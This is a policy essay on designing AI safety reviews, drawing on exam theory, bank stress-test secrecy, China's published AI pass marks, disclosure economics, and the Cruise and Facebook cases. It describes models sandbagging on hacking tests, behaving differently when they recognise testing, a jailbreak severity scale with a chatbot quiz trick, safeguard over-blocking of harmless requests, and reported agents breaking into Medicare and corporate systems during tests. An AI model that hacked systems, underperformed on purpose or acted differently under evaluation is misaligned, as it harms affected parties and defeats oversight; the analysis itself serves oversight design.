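Police who can't watch every road can tell drivers which roads they are watching or keep that secret. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear used this choice to analyze school exams and showed that the better option depends on how much effort learning takes and how much monitoring costs.

The same reasoning applies to safety reviews. Suppose a model has 100 hazards, each of which costs the developer 1 to fix, and the reviewer has time to check only 10. If the reviewer announces which 10, the developer fixes those and ignores the other 90, as long as the penalty for each failure is more than 1.

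If the reviewer keeps its choice secret, each hazard has a 10 per cent chance of being checked. With a penalty of 20 per failure, the expected penalty for leaving a hazard alone is 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than the repair cost of 1, so the developer fixes all 100. With a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the developer fixes none. Secrecy helps only when the penalty is above 10, the cost of a repair divided by the chance of a check. With a weaker penalty, the developer fixes 10 hazards if the test is announced and none if it is secret.

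Higher repair costs strengthen the case for announcing what will be tested. If each repair cost 3, a secret test with a penalty of 20 would get nothing fixed, while an announced one would still get 10 hazards fixed. Lazear similarly concluded that examiners should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning difficult. A small developer with few safety staff may be in that position. More checking weakens the case. If a reviewer could check 25 hazards instead of 10, a secret test would work with a penalty of only 5, because the average penalty for leaving a hazard alone would be 1.25.

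The developer in this example knows what all 100 hazards are, even when it doesn't know which ones the reviewer will check. Suppose instead that the criteria are secret too, and the developer can think of 400 possible hazards but can't tell which 100 count. The chance that the reviewer will check any one of them falls to 2.5 per cent. Even with a penalty of 20, the expected penalty for ignoring one is only 0.5, so the developer fixes none. Lazear's argument for surprise therefore supports hiding the test items, and hiding them works much better if the criteria are public.

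Unlike the hazards in this example, some real hazards are far worse than others, so a reviewer with a weak penalty could announce the ten most dangerous. One repair may also fix several hazards at once. But the example suggests that secrecy suits the EU's AI Office, which can impose large fines, better than AISI, which can't impose any. AISI's main sanction is probably the embarrassment of a bad finding, which works only if other people learn of it.

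### Secret models in bank stress tests

Banking regulators have argued about the same problem for years. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep operating. The regulator uses mathematical models to make these estimates, and the banks want to see the models.

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, worked out what happens if a regulator reveals its stress-test model to banks. In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate. The bank would like to buy the risky asset whatever its quality, but society benefits only if the asset is good enough. A bank that buys it passes the test if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. Otherwise,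 the bank must give up the asset and pay a cost.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys any asset that will pass, including ones it knows are bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to be more careful because it risks buying an asset that fails. Suppose the bank gains 1 if it buys the asset and passes, and loses 3 if it buys the asset and fails. It will buy only if it thinks its chance of passing is above 75 per cent. Bad assets are less likely to pass, so the bank avoids them. But it will also avoid a good asset with a 70 per cent chance of passing, even though society would benefit from the purchase.

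The regulator can fix that by lowering the pass mark until the good asset has, say, an 80 per cent chance of passing. Leitner and Williams found that when the regulator can set the pass mark freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure. But regulators usually have to apply one pass mark to every bank. A mark low enough to reassure a cautious bank may also encourage a reckless one, and if the banks differ enough, complete disclosure is better.

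Partial disclosure can be better still. For example, the regulator could tell banks only whether its estimate for an asset is above a certain level. The *Journal of Finance* version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) found that some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk. The regulator then combines a hard test with a hint that warns banks away from assets that are likely to fail. Executive Order 14409 offers AI developers a roughly similar hint, since they can ask whether a model counts as covered without seeing the threshold.

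AI developers probably differ at least as much as banks do. A failed review might ruin a company with one product but do Google little harm. If a reviewer has to hold both to the same limit, that is a reason, under the theory, to tell them more. Developers can also be too cautious, as the bank was with its good asset. Anthropic deliberately sets its safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, but a developer that can't tell how strict a reviewer will be has a further reason to block useful work.

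Even under the secret regime in this theory, the bank always knows the pass mark before it chooses an asset, and the regulator publicly commits to the rules. Neither Lazear's argument nor this one justifies hiding the limit itself, as the American government does with its classified benchmarks.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The US Federal Reserve ran its first stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis, and told 10 of the 19 banks it tested to raise a total of $75 billion. It described its models only in broad terms until 2019, when it began to publish some equations and show how the models worked on made-up loan portfolios. The results began to matter more to banks in 2020, when the Fed started using them to set part of the capital each bank must hold.

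Banking groups sued the Fed over its stress tests in December 2024. They complained that the Fed's models were "adopted in secret" and led to "vacillating and unexplained" requirements, Banking Dive reported. In their complaint, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published, they supported using the test results to set capital requirements but wanted a chance to comment on how the Fed produced those results. A judge put the case on hold in 2025 while the Fed changed its rules.

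That October the Fed proposed to publish nearly everything about its models. According to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025), this covered each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and why it was chosen over the alternatives. The public would be able to comment every year on the recession scenarios and on any important change to the models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Miran (2025) supported this as a way to make the rules more predictable and improve them through outside scrutiny. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to bring about the proposal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). She thought the tests had always lacked a meaningful way to appeal.

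Michael Barr, who had held Bowman's job before her, was the only governor to vote against the proposal. His *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) had already compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The scenarios are the questions and the models are more like a marking scheme, but a bank that has both can calculate its result before the test and rearrange its assets to get the result it wants.

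Barr had a real example of gaming. In the late 2010s some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the tests. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have been little help in a real recession, because the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prices that rose as the economy got worse. This supports Barr's claim that banks will game a test if they can. Keeping the models mostly secret didn't stop them, since a rough idea of the scenario was enough. Supervisors who looked at what the banks were doing eventually dealt with the problem.

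*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) lists ten objections, several of which would apply to AI. Banks might stop investing in their own ways of finding risks and manage to the Fed's models instead. They might all crowd into assets whose risks the models understate. They would have reason to complain about the parts of a model that are too harsh but not the parts that are too lenient, so a yearly round of comments could gradually weaken the test. And if disclosure turned out to be a mistake, the Fed couldn't undo it, because banks would already know how the models work.

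Barr also calculated that the revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital by roughly $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 tests. That figure measures the effect of changing the models, which the Fed could have done without publishing them. The Fed expected changes to its model of bank revenue to offset much of this increase, though Barr doubted that the offset would last.

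One of Barr's predictions came at least partly true within months. In February 2026 the Fed left banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 while it waited for comments on the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected that the buffers were out of date and that this was the stagnation he had warned about. A one-year delay during a change of system doesn't prove permanent stagnation. But a delay that long would be a much bigger problem for an AI reviewer that had to hold a public consultation before changing any test, because AI changes so much in a year.

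The Fed adopted its final stress test rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. They are largely the same as the proposals. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* reports that the rules settle the models for the 2027 test and that from 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on the total. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count, so a bank will find it harder to look safe by protecting itself against a single shock.

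The banks won the argument over disclosure, but it is too early to say whether Barr was right about the consequences. The smaller swings in requirements aren't good evidence for disclosure either, since averaging two years' results would steady them even if the models were secret.

Barr preferred to stop using the tests to set capital requirements. The Fed could then keep its models secret and try unusual scenarios, while ordinary published rules determined how much capital each bank needed. An AI reviewer could similarly run secret, exploratory tests to learn about new dangers and base its release decisions on published criteria. But it would need a rule for acting on alarming results from the exploratory tests.

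### China's published pass marks

China has the largest working example of published standards for AI reviews. Companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must assess those services and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. Much of the review concerns political and social content, so it can show how published criteria work but not how to test for hacking or weapons risks.

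In early 2024 a Chinese standards committee published detailed requirements in a document called TC260-003. It lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It doesn't contain the test questions. Instead, each company has to build its own question banks to a set size and meet set pass marks:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
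|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent of a sample of 300 |

The test in the last row protects against gaming. A company could pass the first two tests with a model that refused everything, but that model would fail the third. Western reviewers who test only whether safeguards block dangerous requests could also count how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

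Officials also test the models with their own questions. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked other firms for advice, guessed at what to change, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. One company's experience doesn't show how common this was, and about 300 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, so it was possible to meet the standard.

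A company that fails the review knows the list of risks and the pass mark, but not which of its answers the officials disliked. The phrase "core socialist values" leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and a precise figure like 90 per cent doesn't narrow it. The requirements have since become a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. This gives the criteria firmer status, but a company that fails still needs an explanation.

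### A scale for jailbreaks

The Fable 5 dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic outlined a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
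- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

In a harmless example, a library's chatbot is instructed never to give away the endings of crime novels. A reader discovers that it will do so if asked to write a quiz about the last chapter, and posts the trick on a popular forum. Out of 10, the trick might score 1 for capability gain, because anyone can look up the ending online, and 8 for breadth, because it works for nearly every novel in the library. It might score 9 for both how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

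Whether this is a serious jailbreak depends on how one combines the scores. Their average is 6.75 out of 10, which sounds serious. Multiplying them as fractions (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) gives about 0.06, or 0.6 out of 10, which seems much more sensible for a jailbreak that gives people almost nothing new. Anthropic's outline names the four criteria but doesn't include a formula for combining them or a score at which a developer should withdraw a model, so two companies could agree on every score and still disagree about what to do.

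The scale would have helped in June, but it wouldn't have ended the argument. On Anthropic's evidence, the trick that Amazon's researchers found would have scored low for capability gain, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Officials who believed the trick unlocked abilities unique to Mythos would have scored it much higher. But both sides would have known to try the trick on harder code next and compare the results with what other models can do.

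Publishing these criteria seems to carry little risk, since an attacker who reads them learns nothing about how to break a safeguard. But a developer could try to game them by persuading researchers to keep quiet about a jailbreak, which would lower its discoverability score without fixing anything. Scores will also change as other models improve, because the same jailbreak will offer less of an advantage over them even if it does just as much harm.

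The scale was still a draft when Anthropic announced it, and the company expected it to change as more partners commented. Anthropic did promise to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The draft doesn't bind any government to the scale, so the Commerce Department could still object to a jailbreak with a low score.

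### When test items leak

Unlike bank regulators, AI reviewers face the problem that a model may learn the answers to a published test without anyone intending it to cheat. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people post test questions, copy them to other sites and discuss the solutions. A developer can search its training data for exact copies, but it may easily miss a translation or a paraphrase.

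One way to detect whether models have learned a test's questions is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular set of school maths problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both, so a leaked test doesn't always produce a misleading score.

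The effect of a leaked test depends on what it measures. If a model has memorised the solutions to a hacking test, it will look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may face an unnecessary delay. Leaks are more worrying in tests of safeguards. A developer that knows the reviewer's 50 attacks can train the model to refuse those and very little else, which makes the model look safer than it is. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on known hacking tasks without weakening its other abilities.

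Evaluators usually can't test the real danger, so they use a substitute task that a model would supposedly have to master first. Barnett and Thiergart note that failing this task proves little if the model could cause the same harm by another route. A developer who knows the task also knows which route the reviewer is testing.

Keeping the items secret doesn't solve everything, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently at other times.

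### Public criteria and held-back items

It is probably best to publish the criteria, the scoring method and some sample items, but keep the actual test items secret. Developers would know what to aim for, and those that prepared only for the samples would risk failing. The reviewer might also have to leave a few details out of the criteria. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except for anything that would alert malicious people to a new way of causing harm.

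Publishing sample items could lead AI developers to concentrate on attacks that resemble the samples. Leitner and Williams saw a similar problem in the Fed's policy of showing how its models treated made-up loan portfolios. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Duke University, 2020), they warned that too many banks might invest in those particular portfolios because they knew how the Fed would judge them.

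A reviewer can check whether a developer has gamed the tests by comparing results on sample attacks with results on held-back ones. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 95 of 100 sample attacks but only 70 of 100 held-back attacks of the same type and difficulty. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large, so the developer has probably tailored the safeguards to the samples. If they stopped 90 of the held-back attacks, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the reviewer would need to test more attacks to tell.

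The held-back items also have to match the published criteria. If the reviewer announces that it will test attacks by novices and then uses ones that only an expert could carry out, the criteria don't help developers comply. Developers can't check the match without seeing the items, but a few independent experts with security clearance could check it for them. These experts could also look for broken tasks like those that spoiled some results in the international hacking exercise.

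Explaining a failure is harder than publishing criteria. China's system has public criteria and private test items, and the company in Hangzhou still had to guess why its model failed. A useful explanation would name the criterion, describe the type of attack that worked and give a new example of it, without revealing the original. But every explanation reveals a little about the private items, and a developer that could resubmit a model every week might gradually learn most of them from its results. The reviewer would therefore need new items for each resubmission, or a limit on how often a developer can resubmit.

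New test items cost money, especially for hacking tests that rely on flaws nobody else knows about, so a reviewer with a small budget will be tempted to reuse old ones. Each reuse gives more people at more companies a chance to see them. Once the reviewer has stopped using an item and the software's owners have repaired any flaws it relies on, the reviewer could publish it so that outsiders could judge whether past tests were fair.

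## Whether legal compulsion produces more complete information

Secret test items protect only the tests that a reviewer runs itself. A reviewer also relies on the developer's own test results, logs and incident records, and the developer can leave out the bad ones. People who want reviewers to have the power to demand information assume that a legal duty would make developers disclose more of this material, but economists have a well-known argument that companies can be expected to disclose it without a law.

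### Why silence should give a developer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how sellers could come to reveal the quality of their goods voluntarily. Suppose four developers have tested their models and got safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 out of 100. If none publishes its score, customers assume that each model has the average score, 60. The developer with 90 would do better by publishing, so it does. The three remaining models average 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The last two average 40, so the developer with 50 also publishes, and customers can work out that the remaining model is bad.

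This works only if publishing is cheap, developers can't lie about their scores, and customers know that every developer has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it wouldn't hurt the business, because outsiders often can't tell whether a manager has any news. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and withholds a bad one, and buyers who hear nothing can't rule out that the test was inconclusive.

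Suppose 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a battery of tests flags a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If everyone knows that every developer has run the battery, a developer that reports no result must have had a bad one, and the chance that its model is dangerous is 47 per cent. If only half of developers run the battery and nobody can tell which half, that chance is only about 15 per cent. This is not much higher than the 10 per cent for an untested model, so a developer with a bad result loses little by hiding it.

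Real people also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which one player could choose whether to share private information with another. Players shared good news and held back bad news, and many of those on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Safety reviewers are probably more suspicious than the average player, but they may get little feedback, because a hidden danger might take years to cause an accident, or never cause one.

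### Five batteries and one clean result

A developer doesn't have to stay silent to mislead a reviewer. It can run several tests and report only the best result. Using the same figures as before, the table gives the chance that a model is dangerous if the developer runs either one battery or five independent ones:

| What the developer did | What the reviewer sees | Chance that the model is dangerous |
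|---|---|---|
| Ran one battery and would have reported any result | One clean result | 2.4% |
| Ran five and reported only the cleanest | One clean result | 7% |
| Ran five and reported them all | Five clean results | Less than 0.01% |
| Ran five and reported them all | One clean result and four flags | 99% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and a battery of tests flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. If each developer runs one battery, 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones get a clean result, so 2.4 per cent of the models with a clean result are dangerous. If each developer runs five, a dangerous model fails all of them only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). About 67 dangerous models and practically all 900 safe ones then have at least one clean result to show, and the dangerous share rises to 7 per cent.

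An honest clean result lowers the original risk estimate by about three-quarters, while one selected by the developer lowers it by less than a third. The reviewer can't tell the two apart, and the developer hasn't written anything false in either case.

The batteries in this example are independent, but real ones overlap. A dangerous model that fails one will probably fail the others too, so extra attempts would raise its chance of a clean result by less than the table suggests. The overlap would also make five clean results much less reassuring. The basic problem remains, which is why METR wanted OpenAI's assurance that the company knew of no contrary evidence.

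### The Cruise robotaxi

A 2023 road accident is a good test of compulsory reporting because three regulators asked about the same event. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

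Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to the findings that Cruise published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Some of them gave the briefings but didn't mention the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

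| Regulator | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | A spoken summary and a written report, neither of which mentioned the dragging | 3 October |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Nothing about the dragging; by the DMV's account, the video ended when the car first stopped | 13 October, after asking for it |
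| California's utilities commission, which issues permits for driverless passenger services | By phone, that the car had stopped immediately | 19 October, two weeks after a formal data request |

The California DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023). A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the other agency was NHTSA. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video existed, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

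NHTSA had the video from the start but still didn't get an accurate report. It had ordered driverless-car companies to report certain crashes within a day and again on the tenth day, on a form that required "post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 11 October, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, ten days after the DMV suspended its permits.

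It is less clear whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its briefings, that poor internet connections had probably spoiled three of them, and that the evidence didn't establish an intention to deceive. Cruise was paying the firm, though its findings were unflattering. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over its written report, not the failed video. The charge was giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

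The fines were small. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million, a criminal fine of $500,000, and $112,500 to the utilities commission. The last was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Together the fines came to about a quarter of the $8 million that, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024), Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing its permits was probably a far worse punishment. The DMV said it suspended them because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime.

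A legal duty didn't make Cruise candid, but people with no legal powers got even less information. After Cruise knew about the dragging, it kept giving journalists an incomplete account and didn't correct its first press statement. All three regulators, however, had the full video within 17 days.

The powers also helped after the event. As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, so the October omission evidently wasn't the only one. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries.

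Two details of the case would matter in an AI law. NHTSA could easily identify the omission because its form required a description of what happened after the crash. Under the utilities commission's rules, a company can be guilty of misleading the commission by leaving out an essential fact, even unintentionally. A rule that banned only deliberate lies would have been much harder to enforce.

The DMV might also have learned the truth much later if NHTSA hadn't talked to it. An AI developer that reports to a single confidential reviewer wouldn't face that kind of check.

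### A false answer that lasted two years

When Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it wrote that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, and it repeated this in reply to a request for information. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this.

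The Commission could have fined Facebook up to 1 per cent of its turnover, about twice what it imposed, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. The Commission gave Facebook credit for admitting the breach and giving up its right to a hearing. Its approval of the WhatsApp purchase stood, which a European consumer group regretted.

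The Commission could already demand information and punish false answers, but Facebook still gave it a false answer. The Commission found out because WhatsApp later announced the feature. An AI developer that hides a bad test result may never have a reason to reveal it.

A fine deters a company from lying only if the company thinks it might get caught. Suppose revealing a bad result would cost a developer €50 million in delayed sales, and the chance of anyone discovering a lie is 10 per cent. The fine must be above €500 million for lying to cost more than it saves on average. The EU's AI Act allows fines that large only for companies with a turnover of at least about €17 billion. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a fine of just over €100 million would be enough.

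In 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had decided that the purchase would still be acceptable, so its decision didn't depend on Facebook's statement being true. A safety reviewer could likewise ask, for each statement it can't check, whether its conclusion about a model would change if the statement were false. It could then spend its time on the statements that would change its conclusion.

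### Britain's duty of candour for driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has more developed rules. Officials can send a company an information notice that specifies what it must provide, in what form and by when. They can also require the company to take all reasonable steps to get current or former staff to attend an interview. If these demands fail, or the matter is too urgent to wait, officials can ask a magistrate for a warrant to search the company's premises.

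Under the Act, a company commits a crime if it gives officials false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it has a duty to provide. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

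Since a company can't go to prison, the Act also reaches individuals. Officials can require a company to nominate someone who agrees to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits one of these offences, the nominated person does too, unless they took enough care to prevent it. Senior managers are liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The maximum sentence is five years. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

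The Act also gives people a reason to speak freely. If an engineer admits to writing bad code in reply to a notice, prosecutors generally can't use that statement against them in a criminal trial. The main exceptions are trials for giving false information or withholding it.

A similar law for AI might well have caught the developer that ran five batteries and reported one. Four bad results would affect a reasonable observer's view of the model, so a report that left them out could be misleading even if every sentence in it was true. If Cruise had been required to have a nominated person, that person would have had a strong reason to ask what the 100 employees knew before Cruise sent the written report.

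These sections of the Act weren't in force when it became law, so they are better evidence of how to draft a duty of candour than of how well one works. Personal liability could also make answers less complete, because a nominated person who fears prison may send every answer through lawyers, who will make it as short and narrow as they can.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It obtained public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare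 Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 1 September, Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and didn't mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It isn't clear whether Altman knew by then. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for tips about security flaws. Staff at the government agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for nine days.

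| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A designated government contact |

A law that required notice within three days of discovery would have removed most of the middle delay but neither of the others. It would also need a sensible definition of an incident. California's definition probably wouldn't have covered this incident, because nobody was hurt.

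OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That may explain some of the delay, since a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. But the company could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, much as NHTSA's rules at the time of the Cruise crash required one report within a day and another on the tenth day.

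The email was fairly informative. It described how the model had got in, which kinds of files it had read and what it had written to the server, and offered supporting evidence. The government mainly complained about when and how OpenAI told it.

### What punishment can discourage

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs. It had published six other cases of its agents misbehaving the week before Australia announced the breach. Google acknowledged in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a test in May, and Meta disclosed a break-in by a model it was evaluating. These disclosures are good evidence for the voluntary approach, because a reviewer can't demand the records of an incident that nobody has noticed.

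Australia responded by setting up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime. The government had good reason to be angry, but if the law punishes a company for what it finds and doesn't require it to look, another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search its old logs. That would make Dye's problem worse, since some developers would be silent because they had chosen not to know.

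Aviation has dealt with this partly by promising not to punish people who report mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but doesn't run it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA doesn't use them to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

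The voluntary aviation reporting system has collected more than two million reports, many of them about near misses that no investigator would have known to ask about. But it doesn't replace compulsion. Airlines must still notify federal investigators of accidents immediately, and those investigators can demand records and examine the flight recorders. Voluntary reports also can't establish how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

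Copying the aviation reporting system for AI would be difficult. America has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing names from a report might not hide which company it came from. The aviation system also mainly protects individuals who make honest mistakes, while an AI incident may result from a company's decision to save money on security. A similar system for AI would probably suit engineers better than the companies that employ them.

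The other main worry about compulsion is that companies will answer only the question asked. Cruise, for example, played regulators a video without explaining it, which is the sort of thing a company does when it sees disclosure as a formality. Quinn Emanuel blamed an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

After the government opened a criminal investigation, however, Cruise gave prosecutors witnesses, privileged documents and information they couldn't have got elsewhere. The prosecutors took this into account when they agreed to settle. Facebook's cooperation also counted in its favour. A company that faces a serious penalty and can reduce it by being open may therefore volunteer quite a lot of information, though both companies did so only after the authorities had caught them.

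### Matching the remedy to the failure

Cruise and Facebook are well known because they were caught, so they can't tell us how often companies answer compulsory questions honestly. Nor has anyone compared what the same AI developer reveals with and without a legal duty. But the cases do suggest which remedies suit which problems:

| Problem | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports only its best results | A duty to list every relevant test | It leaves a test off the list |
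| The developer gives a false or misleading answer | Penalties for the company and a named person | Nobody discovers the lie |
| Nobody checks what the developer writes | Audits of its logs and interviews with staff | It never recorded the problem |
| The developer avoids looking for incidents, or staff are afraid to report them | A duty to monitor, with protection for prompt reports | Managers conceal a problem that staff haven't seen |

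A duty to list tests would be easy to meet and could achieve a lot. Suppose a developer must log each battery before running it but can still choose which results to show. If it has run five and shows one clean result, the reviewer knows that it is withholding four. A reviewer who assumes that all four were bad will put the chance that the model is dangerous at 99 per cent, so the developer has a strong incentive to show any other clean results it has. Grossman and Milgrom's argument begins to apply again because the list removes doubt about which tests the developer has results for.

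The law would have to define which tests are relevant, because developers test their models constantly during training. It could cover every test for a named danger, such as help with biological weapons, on any version of the model close to the one intended for release. A developer might still try out a test informally and log it only if the model seemed likely to pass. An auditor could look for this by comparing the developer's list of tests with records of computer use, where a large set of tests would leave traces.

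Penalties for false answers are most useful when the questions are specific and the reviewer can check the answers. A developer can easily give an evasive but technically true answer to "Is your model safe?" It is harder to evade "How many times did you run this battery, on which versions, and what were the results?" A final question about anything else that would change a reasonable reviewer's assessment would cover some of what the reviewer didn't think to ask. All these demands would have to stay within the limits that courts place on searches and compelled speech.

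Developers who report an accident by a set deadline should be protected from penalties for the accident itself, but not for concealing it. For example, if a developer could avoid a fine for an accidental break-in by reporting it within 14 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach by 26 August at the latest, six days before Altman met Marles.

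## Whether talks before submission make reviews predictable

A developer can be required to hand over test results without knowing how the reviewer will judge them. To find out before a review starts, it has to ask. Early talks could settle whether the reviewer will examine a model at all, what evidence the developer should bring, which tests will count and what result would be a failure. But talks alone aren't enough to make a review predictable. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and still did not foresee that they would approve its customers one by one.

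The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the most developed systems for talks before submission. It reviews medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. By November 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, over 250 of them in the previous financial year, according to minutes from FDA (2025). Most of these devices do one narrow job, such as spotting a disease on a scan. A general AI model can do thousands of things, so its developer and reviewer would find it harder to agree in advance on what to test.

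### Putting a question to the FDA

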